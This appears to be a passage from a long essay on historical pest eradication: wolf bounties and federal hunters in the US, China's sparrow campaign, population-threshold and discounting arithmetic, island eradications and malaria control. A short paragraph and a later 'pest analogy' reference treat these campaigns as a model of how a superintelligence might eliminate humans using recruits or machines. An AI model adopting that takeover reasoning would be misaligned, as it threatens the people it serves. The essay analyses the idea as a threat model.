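Even an honest hunter has little reason to pursue the last animals. Suppose he can catch 1% of the wolves left in a district each month, the bounty is $5 a wolf, and he could earn $30 a month from other work. If we ignore births, his position changes as follows.

| Wolves left | Average catch | Income at $5 a wolf | Bounty needed to earn $30 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
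| 1,000 | 10 a month | $50 a month | $3 |
| 100 | 1 a month | $5 a month | $30 |
| 10 | 1 every ten months | $0.50 a month | $300 |
| 1 | 1 in about eight years | $0.05 a month | $3,000 |

The hunter gives up when there are still 600 wolves in the district. To keep him hunting, the government has to raise the bounty tenfold each time the number of wolves falls by 90%. Real hunting is less regular, since a good trapper may track one particular wolf and the survivors may be the wariest, but the bounty generally has to rise as wolves become scarcer.

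The government could raise the bounty as wolves became scarce, and the total could still be affordable because it would pay the highest rates for only a few animals. However, a higher bounty makes fraud more profitable at the same time as scarcity makes honest hunting less rewarding. With a bounty of $300, people could profit by raising a wolf pup for less than that or by bringing in a scalp from the next state. Kentucky and New Mexico foresaw such fraud and made claimants swear that they had not bred their wolves for the reward.

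Palmer concluded that bounties had not exterminated a single species in any state. Virginia paid as much as $25 per wolf but took more than two hundred years to get rid of its wolves, and he thought settlement had done more than bounties to make wolves rare in the East. Whiteley argues instead that wolves nearly vanished from the United States because governments set out to remove them, not as a by-product of expansion. The two differ partly because they cover different periods. Palmer wrote in 1896, when wolves were still common in parts of the Great Plains, while Whiteley's account runs to the mid-twentieth century and includes government hunters. But they also disagree about the eastern wolves, and that is difficult to settle because the same settlers cleared the forest, shot the deer and collected the bounties.

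Bounties can sometimes eradicate a predator. The Tasmanian government's payments helped to wipe out the thylacine, which lived on a single island. In 1882 France raised its wolf bounty to the equivalent of $30 to $40, and over the next twelve years it paid for nearly 8,000 wolves. The French had wiped out their wolves by about 1930. This success fits Palmer's conditions fairly well, because France's national government could set one rate for the whole country, while the American states never managed to set a common rate.

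### The Biological Survey's hunters

The federal government at first supplemented the bounties and later competed with them. The Forest Service hired trappers to kill wolves in Oregon's national forests in 1905, and two years later Vernon Bailey's estimates of livestock losses strengthened the case for doing more. During the First World War the army needed meat, and western members of Congress asked for help protecting herds. In 1915 Congress gave the Biological Survey $125,000 for experiments and demonstrations in controlling wolves, prairie dogs and other animals that harmed livestock, according to Oregon State University Extension Service's *Predator Control* (1976), a history written for farmers. The Survey used part of the money to hire hunters.

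The Survey's officials then argued publicly against bounties. A. F. Averill, its chief inspector for Oregon and Washington, told readers of the *Oregonian* in April 1917 that bounties were inefficient and that salaried hunters under federal supervision would do better. A bulletin from the USDA (1918) said that bounties gave no permanent relief from rodents and cost far more than poison. The *Yearbook of the Department of Agriculture, 1920* (1920) said that bounties had depleted local treasuries while the pests survived. These officials wanted the work for their own agency, which is a reason to discount their criticisms, though Palmer had made the same ones when the Survey had no hunters to promote.

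The Survey planned to send hunters where bounty hunters had little reason to go. Ranchers had usually killed predators near their own herds. The federal trappers also worked in remote country and tried to reduce the whole population, including animals that had never encountered cattle.

The results up to 1921 appear in USDA's *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals*, a press release with a cheerful opening about Uncle Sam's "game bag". In six years, between 200 and 500 federal hunters, together with state employees working alongside them, had killed 156,150 predators:

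| Animal | Number killed, 1915–1921 |
|---|---|
| Coyotes | 133,604 |
| Bobcats and lynxes | 17,842 |
| Wolves | 3,630 |
| Mountain lions | 668 |
| Bears | 406 |

These are counts of scalps, so they leave out most of the animals that died of poison, because the hunters often never found the bodies. The department thought that including them would probably double the total. The Survey presumably knew even less about how many other animals had eaten the bait.

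The hunters killed 594 wolves in fiscal year 1921, the last of these years. There were 200 to 500 hunters, so each killed between one and three wolves on average. A man could not have lived on the bounties for three wolves a year, even at Virginia's old top rate of $25. He would have hunted coyotes instead, which were about forty times as numerous in the catch. A salary let a hunter spend months pursuing one wolf that his supervisor wanted dead.

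The National Park Service ran its own campaign against wolves in Yellowstone. Officials reported killing 36 wolves there in 1918 and eight in 1923, and rangers killed the last two, both pups, in 1926. By the middle of the century, wolves had almost disappeared from the lower 48 states, apart from a remnant around northern Minnesota.

Ranchers' hired hunters had killed enormous numbers of wolves on the plains before 1900, and most states kept paying bounties while the Survey's hunters worked. The Survey's particular contribution was to kill the scattered survivors, which bounties are worst at reaching.

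### How an agency gains an interest in continuing

An agency of salaried hunters has a different weakness. Its employees are not paid per wolf, so they have less reason to spare the last one, but its managers need a reason to request funding again the next year.

The 1921 press release put the damage done by an average wolf or mountain lion at $1,000, a stock-killing bear at $500 and a coyote or bobcat at $50, and invited readers to imagine the losses that the hunters had prevented. On these values, the animals killed in 1921 would have done about $2.1 million of damage. But nobody had measured any reduction in livestock losses. The department had multiplied its kills by assumed values, so killing more animals would always make the programme look more successful, even if ranchers were losing as many calves as before.

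By the same arithmetic, wolves accounted for only about 28% of the Survey's supposed savings in 1921, while coyotes and bobcats accounted for nearly two-thirds. The Survey could therefore exterminate wolves and still have most of its case for funding. Coyotes could justify its budget for much longer, since they did kill sheep and nobody seemed able to get rid of them. Whiteley notes that they may even have extended their range under the bounties. In 1921 the hunters killed about 24,000 coyotes, and by the early 1960s the federal programme and its partners were killing nearly 90,000 in a year.

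Officials described their aim in different ways. The 1918 bulletin advertised "practical methods of extermination" for rodents. A later field manual of the Biological Survey stated that its policy towards harmful wild animals "has been and will continue to be one of control". Whatever the hunters had hoped for, control was all they achieved with coyotes, but the wolf disappeared from most of the country.

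The agency also survived repeated criticism. According to the Oregon State University Extension Service, by 1930 many biologists and conservationists thought the killing had gone too far. The Survey's successors moved to a new department, took a new name and said they would concentrate on land near livestock. After the Second World War they began using two new poisons extensively. A committee of biologists criticized the programme in 1964, and the agency changed its name again. After a second committee reported in 1972, President Nixon banned poisoning predators on public land, and federal agents turned to killing particular animals that farmers complained about. The agency's present-day successor, Wildlife Services, still kills hundreds of thousands of native animals a year.

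In *Predatory Bureaucracy*, the conservationist Michael Robinson argues that political pressure turned a research office into an eradication agency. A review in High Country News summarizes his account, in which the pressure came from cattle and sheep owners. If this account is right, the agency's own interest only partly explains why it lasted so long, because ranchers still wanted the service and coyotes still killed lambs. The agency's interest and the ranchers' demand are hard to separate when the people who want the killing also help to pay for it. Officials seem to have seen this difficulty. In 1963, the questions for a committee reviewing the programme included whether it should serve anyone who provided the funds or only where an examination had shown a need, and whether the programme had a definite long-range goal after almost fifty years of employing hunters.

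A permanent agency and a Hanoi rat farmer both benefit when there are more pests to kill, but the farmer has to keep his own rats alive, while a salaried hunter has no need to spare any animals. The agency can keep its budget by adding target species or covering a larger area. It may therefore be quite capable of eradicating one species and still have strong reasons not to disband.

### China's Four Pests campaign

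In 1955, while China's leaders were drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating grain. Mao put the birds on a list of four pests that the country was to eliminate within seven years. The leaders used neither large bounties nor a small corps of hunters against sparrows. According to *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025), biologists objected that sparrows also ate insects, but Mao went ahead.

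The Chinese Communist Party ran the campaign through every level of the state. Its Central Committee launched the campaign in February 1958 and encouraged ordinary people to form "sanitation teams", according to The World of Chinese's *Decades ago, the whole nation was mobilized to fight sparrows* (2017). Mao repeatedly raised the subject at meetings that spring, and the newspapers reported it. A front-page headline in the *Beijing Daily* on 16 April, reproduced in Everyday Life in Maoist China's *Beijing newspaper article about the Four pests campaign from 1958* (2025), announced that a citywide battle to surround and annihilate the sparrows was about to begin.

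Local governments then set up special teams, which directed millions of state employees and volunteers. Some pulled down nests, broke eggs and killed chicks. Others shot at the sparrows with slingshots or beat pots and pans beneath the trees, so that the birds could not land and eventually dropped from exhaustion. In Beijing, people turned out every morning and again from 4 to 7.30 p.m., when the birds were leaving or returning to their nests, according to the encyclopedia article *Four Pests campaign*.

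Noise works against sparrows only if nearly everyone makes it at once, because a bird driven from one courtyard can otherwise rest in the next. According to one account that Frank and colleagues cite, some sparrows took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy in Beijing, and the staff refused to let the crowd in. People surrounded the embassy with drums for two days, after which the Poles had to clear away the dead birds with shovels.

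The organizers made little use of money. *Eliminate the Four Pests (1958)*, a history of the campaign's posters, explains that workplaces, government offices and schools competed with one another, and that people who handed in the most rats' tails or dead sparrows, flies and mosquitoes won non-cash rewards. Frank and colleagues say that local officials gave priority to sparrows because they were the easiest of the four pests to kill. The contests probably encouraged this, since officials needed large totals to report.

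Children were especially useful to the campaign. As early as August 1955, the Communist Youth League had told its branches to organize rural children into groups that kept birds off the crops, and to give awards to those who did well. *Game, Glory and Violence* (Wu, 2019), a student paper on children in the campaign, says that Hunan province honoured six people for killing sparrows. The three adults had killed 47, 80 and 108, and the three children 14, 6 and 88. Six sparrows is a low number for a provincial award, and Wu thinks that officials were giving children a special incentive to join in. The magazine *Children's Epoch* put young pest-killers on its cover that June (Mao Era Objects, *Children's Magazines*).

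Many of the children were also enjoying themselves. Slingshots were cheap, most boys knew how to make one, and hunting sparrows was more fun than school. Wu reports that some pupils in Shanghai used the campaign as an excuse to skip class, and that their teachers were afraid to criticize them. Organizers could send out millions of people to kill sparrows but had little control over what each person targeted. Some of the pupils who went to a cemetery for sparrows shot at the photographs on the gravestones instead. In Hunan, a hunting party of young people and children killed two goats, and their elders praised the day's results.

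The effort was also hard to keep up. Activity fell in the second half of 1958, as the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for rapid industrial and agricultural growth, made other demands on people. Frank and colleagues put the number of sparrows killed in 1958 and 1959 at about two billion, roughly three for every person in China, and describe the species as nearly extinct there by the end. In March 1960, after insects had multiplied, Mao told the country to stop killing sparrows and replaced them with bedbugs on the list of pests.

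### Cost, completeness and willing people

Salaried hunters were not obviously cheaper than bounties. Palmer's bounty total comes to about $120,000 a year, close to what Congress first gave the Survey in 1915. The federal money came on top of state bounties, and states and counties added matching funds. But the federal money paid for hunters who would keep looking for wolves after most of them were dead, which bounties rarely did.

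China's campaign needed very little cash, but it probably used more labour than any other. If a million people in Beijing spent three and a half hours one evening chasing sparrows, they worked as many hours as 500 full-time hunters would in about three and a half years. Those hours don't appear in any budget, because people gave up sleep, schooling and farm work rather than money.

The sparrow campaign seems to have come much closer to eradication than the others. It nearly eliminated sparrows from China in two years, whereas American governments spent three centuries trying to eradicate wolves. However, the same crowds were also supposed to eliminate rats, flies and mosquitoes, and did not. Posters were still promoting the campaign against flies in the early 1970s. Sparrows were unusually vulnerable to crowds because they nested around houses, were active in daylight and could not keep flying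 for long. Crowds banging saucepans would probably have done little harm to wolves in Montana, which would have heard them approaching.

The methods also need very different numbers of willing people. The Survey covered much of the American West with at most 500 hunters. A bounty doesn't require the government to recruit anyone, since it pays whoever takes part, but people who come for the money may find an easier way to earn it than hunting. A mass campaign needs most of the population to take part, or at least not to interfere.

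All these campaigns depended on people who could refuse, cheat or get bored. Hanoi's sewer workers refused, its rat farmers cheated, and Worfield's parishioners lost interest within a few years. A superintelligence that had to recruit people to act against other people would face the same problems, probably in a worse form, because its recruits would belong to the target species. One that controlled enough machines would need no recruits, and its machines would have no incentive to spare breeding females, as bounty hunters do to collect more bounties the next year.

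## When killing every last animal is possible and worth its cost

Eradicating a species takes more than people willing to do it. If the animals breed faster than hunters can kill them, a campaign can run until its money is gone without getting any closer to eradication. Even where hunters could kill every animal, tolerating a few may be cheaper.

### How much killing it takes

Suppose that a population multiplies by L each year when nobody hunts it. If L is 1.4, then 100 animals become 140 in a year, after births and natural deaths. If people then kill a share h of the 140, the number left for every animal at the start is L × (1 − h). The population shrinks only when this is less than 1, which means that

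h > 1 − 1/L

When L is 1.4, the threshold is about 29%: 100 animals become 140, and hunters have to kill 40 to bring the population back to 100. The threshold rises to 75% when L is 4, so hunters have to kill 300 of every 400 animals just to stop the population growing.

Bomford and O'Brien collected growth rates for four feral animals whose numbers people had been reducing. The last column applies the formula to them.

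| Animal | Growth in a year | L | Share people must kill to stop the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feral horse | 20% | 1.20 | 17% |
| Feral donkey | 23% | 1.23 | 19% |
| Feral goat | 75% | 1.75 | 43% |
| Feral pig | 86% | 1.86 | 46% |

Eradication can still take decades if hunters only narrowly exceed the threshold. If L is 4 and hunters kill 80% of the animals every year, the population falls by only a fifth a year, and 1,000 animals take about 31 years to fall to one. If hunters kill 90% every year, the same decline takes less than eight years.

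L also changes during the campaign. An undisturbed population has usually filled its habitat, so births and deaths roughly balance and L is close to 1. When people kill some of the animals, the survivors have more food and space, and more of their young live. Eradication therefore depends on the L the animals reach when they are scarce. If L rises from 1.4 to 1.8, the threshold rises from 29% to 44%. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, hunters took 12 years to remove the feral goats. The vegetation recovered in the meantime, and the surviving goats doubled their birth rate. According to Bomford and O'Brien, the hunters then had to remove twice the proportion of goats to keep the herd shrinking.

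### Why wolves vanished and coyotes spread

Wolves have a fairly low threshold. For *Population Dynamics and Harvest Characteristics of Wolves in the Central Brooks Range* (2008), Adams, Stephenson and colleagues tracked 50 wolves with radio collars in northern Alaska and compared wolf studies from across North America. They found that people could kill up to about 29% of a population each year without affecting whether it grew or shrank. This figure comes from field data, so its match with the result for L = 1.4 is a coincidence. Creel and Rotella (2010) estimated a lower limit of 22.4% a year for wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains, though Gude (2012) objects that they did not explicitly allow for differences in how many young wolves each population was adding. On either estimate, killing half the wolves every year would have made the population shrink.

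The way wolves replace their losses also made them vulnerable to eradication. Adams and colleagues found that wolves offset hunting mainly by moving between areas, and hardly at all by having more pups. Young wolves travel a long way, and nearly half the yearlings left the Alaskan study area each year. When hunters clear one valley, wolves from the next can fill it. But government hunters in the American campaign worked in remote country too, so eventually few valleys had enough wolves to replace those killed elsewhere.

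Coyotes can withstand much heavier killing. In 1975 Guy Connolly and W. M. Longhurst built a simulation to find out how much. They started with 100 breeding coyotes, and each simulated year they added the pups, subtracted the coyotes that people killed, and then subtracted those that died of other causes. They assumed that coyotes would breed more and die less often of natural causes as their numbers fell. In a full population, 60% of adult females and none of the yearlings had pups, in litters averaging 4.5. As the population approached zero, 90% of adult females and 70% of yearlings had pups, in litters averaging nine, and natural deaths fell to 10% a year.

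The threshold can be roughly calculated from these assumptions. If 100 coyotes live in a nearly empty landscape, half of them are female, and 80% of the females breed, they have 40 litters of nine, or 360 pups, bringing the total to 460. After 10% die naturally, 414 remain. L is therefore about 4.1, and people would have to kill roughly 76% of the coyotes each year. The full simulation gave nearly the same answer. The population survived indefinitely when people killed 70% a year and took about 50 years to die out when they killed 75%. If the killing stopped, a heavily reduced population recovered within three to five years.

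The exact percentages deserve little trust. In its *Complaint About Information Quality* (2017), PEER, a campaign group for public employees, asked the US Department of Agriculture to stop relying on the simulation. It quoted Connolly and Longhurst's warning that their birth and death curves were "largely speculative", and cited later research suggesting that hunted coyotes have litters of much the same size but raise more of their pups. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it weakens the general conclusion less, since a surviving pup adds to L whatever the size of its litter. PEER also pointed out that Connolly and Longhurst had "emphatically" not recommended eradication.

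Newer fieldwork suggests that coyote populations, like wolf populations, recover largely because animals move in from elsewhere. *Why are coyote populations difficult to control?* (2017) describes a study by John Kilgo and colleagues of a population before and during heavy trapping. Pregnancy rates and litters rose somewhat, but the population's total breeding capacity fell because a larger share of the coyotes were juveniles, which rarely have pups. Numbers recovered mainly because young coyotes came in from outside looking for territories. Connolly and Longhurst left immigration out of their model because they could not find a workable way to simulate it, so they probably underestimated how fast coyotes return to a small trapped area.

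However, immigration cannot explain how coyotes survived across the whole American West, because the coyotes that enter one county come from another. Somewhere, coyotes must have been reproducing faster than people were killing them. Dunlap (1986) writes in *American Wildlife Policy and Environmental Ideology* that sheep owners wanted the coyote exterminated as cheaply as possible. After the Second World War, federal agents set out carcasses laced with Compound 1080, a poison so strong that a few mouthfuls of bait killed a coyote. By 1950 they had 16,668 of these bait stations, which "covered" about half of the West and 91% of Idaho.

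By the early 1970s the federal programme was killing between 60,000 and 100,000 coyotes a year. Nobody knew what share of the population this was. If the West had held only 300,000 coyotes after the pups were born, killing 100,000 would have removed a third of them, less than half the share the simulation required. Agents did not find every coyote they poisoned, so the true share was higher, but evidently not high enough. Coyotes probably also benefited from the campaign against wolves, which kill coyotes and eat some of the same prey.

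This bears on premise 1 of the pest analogy, that humans remove animals that threaten their interests. Western sheep owners settled for controlling coyotes because nobody could get rid of them at a price the owners would pay, not because the owners were content to live with them. A pest's survival may be better evidence of what people could do than of what they wanted.

### Rats in Baltimore

History News Network's *Rats Are as Bad as Human Beings in Some Ways*, an extract from a book by Lee Alan Dugatkin, describes a campaign against rats in Baltimore. In October 1942 the mayor paid for workers to help researchers at Johns Hopkins University test a new poison, ANTU, on 200 city blocks. The poison often killed 80 to 95% of the rats on a block, and the delighted mayor gave the team another $25,000. The city went on to treat 4,160 blocks, and by 1944 the campaign had killed nearly a million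 rats. But within months of a poisoning, the number of rats on a block returned to its earlier level, typically about 150.

Coyotes refill an area largely by moving in from outside, but Baltimore's rats almost never crossed from one block to another, so the survivors and their young must have refilled each block. A block that falls from 150 rats to 15 needs only a little over three doublings to recover. If the rats can multiply tenfold between one poisoning and the next, L for that interval is 10 and the threshold is 90%, so a poison that kills nine rats in ten doesn't lastingly reduce their number.

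John Calhoun, one of the researchers, studied the same puzzle by releasing 112 extra rats on a block that already had between 100 and 150. The residents attacked the newcomers, which died at about three times the residents' rate, and within a few days the total had dropped by 15% and was heading back towards 150. The block had food for many more, so something about rat society, probably fighting, seemed to hold the number down, and poisoning removed that limit by killing the rats that would have fought.

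*A Perspective on Rat Control*, by the project's leader, David Davis, reports trials on four blocks. On three of them, a skilled technician put out the poison warfarin. It killed 96% of the rats on the block with the fewest, 85% on the next and 69% on the block with the most, where the rat population soon returned to its original size. On the fourth block, city health inspectors made landlords and tenants repair floors, cement cellars, fix plumbing and clean yards, and the rats eventually disappeared.

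Davis argued that poison leaves the same food and shelter for fewer rats, so each survivor does better. Repairs reduce how many rats a block can support, slow their breeding and make the remaining rats easier to kill. He supposed the work would cost about $50 a house, and he counted only $10 of this as rat control because the residents also got a better house. Evidence from one block is weak, and Davis accepted that some districts could not afford even moderate sums. But removing an animal's food and shelter is a way to lower L, and it can make eradication possible where killing alone would fail.

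Cities have mostly kept killing rats without eradicating them. *Trophic Garnishes* reports a study in which researchers trapped rats in the same 20 city alleys in successive years, removing 276 in the first year and 267 in the second. An intensive campaign in parts of Salvador, Brazil, cut the rat population by half in 2015, according to Route Fifty's *Our War Against Urban Rats Could be Leading to Swift Evolutionary Changes* (2019). The surviving population needed to double only once to return to its earlier size.

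### What eradication is worth

The savings from eradication come later, so comparing it with control means estimating what those savings are worth today. Economists do this with a discount rate. At 5% a year, saving $10 million every year forever is worth $10 million ÷ 0.05, or $200 million, because $200 million in the bank at 5% interest would earn $10 million a year.

Eradication pays when

C < p × A / r

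A campaign is worth trying when its expected benefit, pA/r, exceeds its cost, C, where p is the chance of success, A is the yearly cost that success would end, and r is the discount rate. Suppose a campaign costs $150 million and would save $10 million a year, with a discount rate of 5%. The expected benefit is $160 million at an 80% chance of success, which justifies the campaign, but only $140 million at 70%, which does not. This calculation assumes that a failed campaign brings no benefit, which is only slightly too pessimistic because pest populations recover quickly from low numbers.

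The risk of reinvasion reduces the benefit further. If the animals have a 5% chance of returning each year, and their return would end the savings, the discount rate effectively rises from 5% to 10%. The savings are then worth $10 million ÷ 0.10, or $100 million, half of what they were. The $150 million campaign would now lose money even if it were certain to succeed.

| Discount rate | Yearly chance of reinvasion | Value of saving $10 million a year | Most worth paying at an 80% chance of success |
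|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | $500 million | $400 million |
| 2% | 5% | $143 million | $114 million |
| 5% | None | $200 million | $160 million |
| 5% | 5% | $100 million | $80 million |
| 10% | None | $100 million | $80 million |

Eradication is worth much more to patient people than to impatient ones, but only if the animals don't return. Without reinvasion, someone who discounts future benefits at 2% a year should be willing to pay two and a half times as much as someone who discounts them at 5%. With a 5% yearly risk of reinvasion, the more patient person should pay only about 40% more. Bomford and O'Brien describe a hypothetical eradication that pays for itself within 30 years at a discount rate of zero but not at 10%. At 10%, a saving of $10 million in 30 years is worth only about $570,000 today.

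The yearly cost, A, is easy to exaggerate. It should include what people spend on control and the damage that still occurs, but not the damage that control prevents, which can be large. Dunlap reports that in trials during the 1940s, bait stations poisoned with thallium cut sheep losses to predators by 75 to 96% in the test areas. Eradication would save a rancher who already had that protection only the price of the bait and the sheep that predators still killed.

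Some harms and benefits of eradication are hard to value in money. When Britain eradicated the muskrat, a North American rodent that had escaped into the wild, trappers caught seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles. Eradication can also save a species. Many islands are the last suitable habitat for an endangered bird or reptile, and if rats are about to wipe it out there, limiting the damage may not be enough. A conservationist may then reasonably pay far more for eradication than any farmer would.

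### Why the last animals cost most

The long searches that drive bounty hunters away near the end also raise costs for governments that pay hunters by the day. On Raoul Island, which covers only 2,943 hectares, the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days to find and kill, and removing each of the last five cost $10,000. The remaining goats were scarce, and after surviving a dozen annual hunts they had also learned to avoid hunters and dogs.

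The last few goats do almost no damage, so an agency that aims only to control goats would leave them alone. An agency that aims to eradicate them also has to consider their descendants. If hunters reduce 1,000 goats to ten and stop, and the population then grows by 75% a year, it will return to 1,000 in just over eight years. Nearly all the long-term value of the campaign therefore depends on killing the last ten.

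Hunters have found ways to make the search cheaper. They fit a captured goat with a radio collar and release it. Goats like company, so this "Judas goat" leads the hunters to the others. This does not work well with feral pigs, which are less sociable. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, trapping stopped working when possums became scarce, and specially trained dogs found the rest. Changing methods also mattered because some animals will never enter a trap and others will never touch a bait. If these habits are inherited, using one method year after year leaves a population made up of the animals it cannot kill.

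Managers then have to find out whether any animals survived. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* explains that animals may remain even if none are seen after a poison drop, and that only a careful search of the whole area can make managers more certain. If a campaign had an 80% chance of success, and a search that would detect survivors 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance that the animals are gone rises to about 98%. That gain is valuable, but a search this thorough may be very expensive, so managers usually wait for any survivors to breed until they become obvious, and then repeat the operation.

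Bomford and O'Brien give six conditions that cover both biology and economics. Eradication is possible only if people can remove the animals faster than they increase at every population size, none arrive from outside, and every animal able to breed is at risk of removal. Eradication is better than continued control only if people can detect the animals when they are scarce, the discounted benefits exceed the costs, and the public and the law allow it. Public or legal opposition has stopped campaigns that were otherwise practical. The US Navy was shooting feral goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, when a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The Navy had to switch to non-lethal methods, which did not work.

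### Alberta's rats

Alberta has kept itself almost free of rats even though it is not an island. Its success depended on geography and on starting early. Brown rats had spread west across Canada for decades before they reached the province's eastern border in 1950. The Rocky Mountains to the west, cold and thinly settled forest to the north, and sparsely populated country to the south protect Alberta, so rats could arrive in large numbers only from Saskatchewan. The province concentrated its inspections and poison in a strip along that border. It also banned pet rats.

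The province therefore never had to do what Baltimore attempted. It killed small groups of newly arrived animals on farms near the border, before they could spread to the cities. Bomford and O'Brien observe that eradication is most likely to succeed soon after a species arrives, when it occupies a small area and people are not yet used to living with it.

Alberta does not meet the condition that no animals arrive from outside, because a few rats still get in. The province still looks for them and kills them, more than seventy years after it began. Most of Alberta gets nearly all the benefits of eradication, but taxpayers have to keep funding the work, whereas eradication normally justifies its high initial cost by ending the spending. This makes sense for Alberta because guarding one border costs much less than fighting rats in every barn and sewer. A city like Baltimore could not do the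 same, because rats already live there.

### Islands

The sea helps keep pests from returning to an island after eradication, much as Alberta's inspectors keep rats from spreading in from Saskatchewan. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. They report that 1,081 of the 1,227 completed attempts (88%) succeeded.

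That rate leaves out 167 cases in which the animals later returned, 135 of them involving rats. If these count as failures, the rate falls to 78% for all species and 72% for rats. Rats came back after about one in five of the eradications that had removed them. Spatz and colleagues acknowledge that people under-report failures, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. Even so, they are far higher than on continents.

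Rats account for more than half of all the attempts, even though they can refill a city block within months, because poison can kill them faster than they breed. The killing threshold depends on how much a population grows between one round of killing and the next. If a helicopter spreads poison bait over a whole island in a few days and every rat eats some, none of them has time to breed, and L hardly matters. Poison was the main method in 95% of the successful rat eradications. In Baltimore, the poison killed rats just as quickly, but it left some alive on almost every block.

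Complete coverage is easiest on a small island where nobody lives. Half of the successful rat eradications covered about ten hectares or less. Only 49 of the 545 were on inhabited islands, where rats can eat stored food instead of bait, and residents may object to poison near their children and dogs. The success rate for all species on inhabited islands was 82%, only a little lower than the overall figure. But managers presumably attempt eradication on the inhabited islands where they expect to succeed, so the odds may be worse on others.

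Managers have become more ambitious. The number of eradications a year peaked in the mid-2000s, but the area they covered kept growing because teams moved on to larger islands and more islands with people on them.

Isolation may matter more than how fast an animal breeds. People eradicated muskrats and coypus, a large South American rodent, from Britain. Both breed quickly but spread slowly. Mink breed much more slowly but travel much further, and a British campaign against them failed. The muskrats in Scotland were an isolated population of fewer than 5,000. Similar campaigns against muskrats failed in continental Europe, where they were widespread.

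### Predator Free 2050

New Zealand is now trying to apply the island method to an entire country. It is surrounded by sea and has more experience than any other country, having carried out nearly a quarter of the world's island eradications. But it covers about 27 million hectares, roughly 2,400 times the area of Campbell Island, and more than five million people live there. It also has to remove several species, and Landcare Research notes that New Zealand has eradicated several together only on a small scale, for instance in fenced sanctuaries like Maungatautari.

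In 2026, with 24 years left, the programme was still a set of regional efforts, a long way from a national campaign. New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026), a ministers' announcement from June, promised the Auckland region NZ$10 million over five years. Part of the money will start the first urban elimination project on the mainland in Auckland, the country's largest city. The government had also recently given NZ$5.5 million to a project in Wellington and was supporting more than 20 large projects and thousands of community ones. The country was still learning how to clear a large city, and the ministers presented the Auckland work partly as a way to develop tools for use elsewhere.

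The mainland projects have to deal with rats from neighbouring land. Predator Free NZ's *When rats come back…* describes research in forest where people had killed the rats. Rats reappeared first near the edges of the treated area and reached the middle later, so the researchers concluded that they were coming from neighbouring untreated forest. They suggested treating larger areas, using lakes or high mountains as boundaries, and killing intensively along the edge.

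Larger areas help because they have less edge for their size. A square 10 kilometres across has 40 kilometres of edge around 100 square kilometres. A square 100 kilometres across has 400 kilometres of edge around 10,000 square kilometres, a tenth as much edge per square kilometre. An expanding project therefore costs less to defend per hectare, but its total edge and the total cost of guarding that edge can keep rising until the project reaches the coast.

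As long as part of the mainland still has rats, stoats and possums, every cleared district has to guard against them. Once the last district is clear, the country only has to watch its ports and shores, so much of the saving comes at the very end. At a 5% discount rate, a saving that begins in 2050 is worth less than a third of the same saving today. On purely financial grounds, a government could easily conclude that permanent pest control around the most valuable forests was a better investment than eradication.

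New Zealanders who support the programme reasonably answer that they aren't mainly trying to save money. Native birds benefit wherever predators become scarce, so a project that falls short of eradication still does some good, whereas a failed rat-poisoning on a remote island might be wasted. Discounting the future also looks less sensible when the alternative is losing a species for ever.

Their harder problem is finding a method that works across the whole country. In the mid-1990s, Bomford and O'Brien judged it highly unlikely that anyone could eradicate a widespread pest from an entire country with the techniques then available. Teams have since cleared much larger islands, but mostly by dropping poison from the air where few or no people live, and nobody will do that over a city like Auckland. Reaching the target will probably take either far more trapping than the country has so far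 paid for or a new tool, such as a gene drive that spreads infertility through the wild population.

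## Eradicating insects and the carriers of disease

One female mosquito may lay a hundred eggs or more at a time, so mosquitoes can replace their losses much faster than the coyotes that survived America's poisoning campaigns. Killing every mosquito over a large area therefore looks nearly hopeless. But people who fight mosquitoes usually want to end a disease, and a disease can disappear while the insect that carries it survives.

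### When a disease stops spreading

*Plasmodium*, the single-celled parasite that causes malaria, needs both people and mosquitoes. An *Anopheles* mosquito picks it up by biting an infected person. The parasite then develops inside the mosquito for ten days or more before another bite can pass it on.

Whether malaria spreads depends on R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. If R is 2, then 1,000 cases lead to 2,000, and those lead to 4,000. If R is 0.5, they lead to 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only about one is left. Health workers can therefore end malaria by keeping R below 1 until the infected people have recovered. Ronald Ross, the British doctor who discovered that mosquitoes carry malaria, argued before the First World War that nobody needed to kill every mosquito, and George Macdonald developed the mathematics in the 1950s. A simplified version of it is

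R = D × B × s × F × c

D is the number of days a person stays infectious, B is the number of mosquito bites that person gets each day, s is the share of mosquitoes that live long enough for the parasite to mature, F is the number of people each surviving mosquito then bites, and c is the chance that both bites transmit the parasite.

Suppose that people stay infectious for 60 days and get one bite a day, that c is 10%, that the parasite matures in ten days, and that a mosquito bites every three days. If 10% of mosquitoes die each day, about 35% live for ten days, and each survivor then bites about three more people. R is then 60 × 1 × 0.349 × 3.16 × 0.1, or about 6.6. To get R below 1 just by reducing the number of mosquitoes, people would have to remove about 85% of them.

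Spraying insecticide on indoor walls works better, because many *Anopheles* rest on a wall after feeding. If the spray raises the daily death rate from 10% to 30%, only about 3% of mosquitoes live for ten days, and each survivor bites fewer than one more person on average. R falls to about 0.16, even if people get as many bites as before, because most of the mosquitoes that bite them are too young to pass on malaria.

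These numbers are only an illustration. In parts of tropical Africa, researchers have estimated R above 100, and the spraying in the example, which cuts R about fortyfold, would not be enough there. R also goes back up when the spraying stops, so one infected traveller could start a new outbreak, and somebody has to keep watching for cases as long as the mosquito survives.

### Sardinia, 1946–1950

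Sardinia had the worst malaria in Italy, with almost 75,000 reported cases in 1946. *Program to Eradicate Malaria in Sardinia, 1946–1950* (Tognotti, 2009) uses letters and diaries to show that the sponsors of the campaign that ended it had different aims. Italian officials wanted to get rid of malaria. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity which directed the technical work, wanted to find out whether it was possible to eradicate a native mosquito, *Anopheles labranchiae*. George Strode, the scientific director of its international health division, wrote that this was "the only reason that I was interested in the proposal".

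The campaign began with indoor spraying, which shortens mosquitoes' lives. By June 1947, workers had sprayed the insecticide DDT in every room of every house in about 85% of Sardinia's towns and villages. They also treated outhouses and the island's ancient stone towers.

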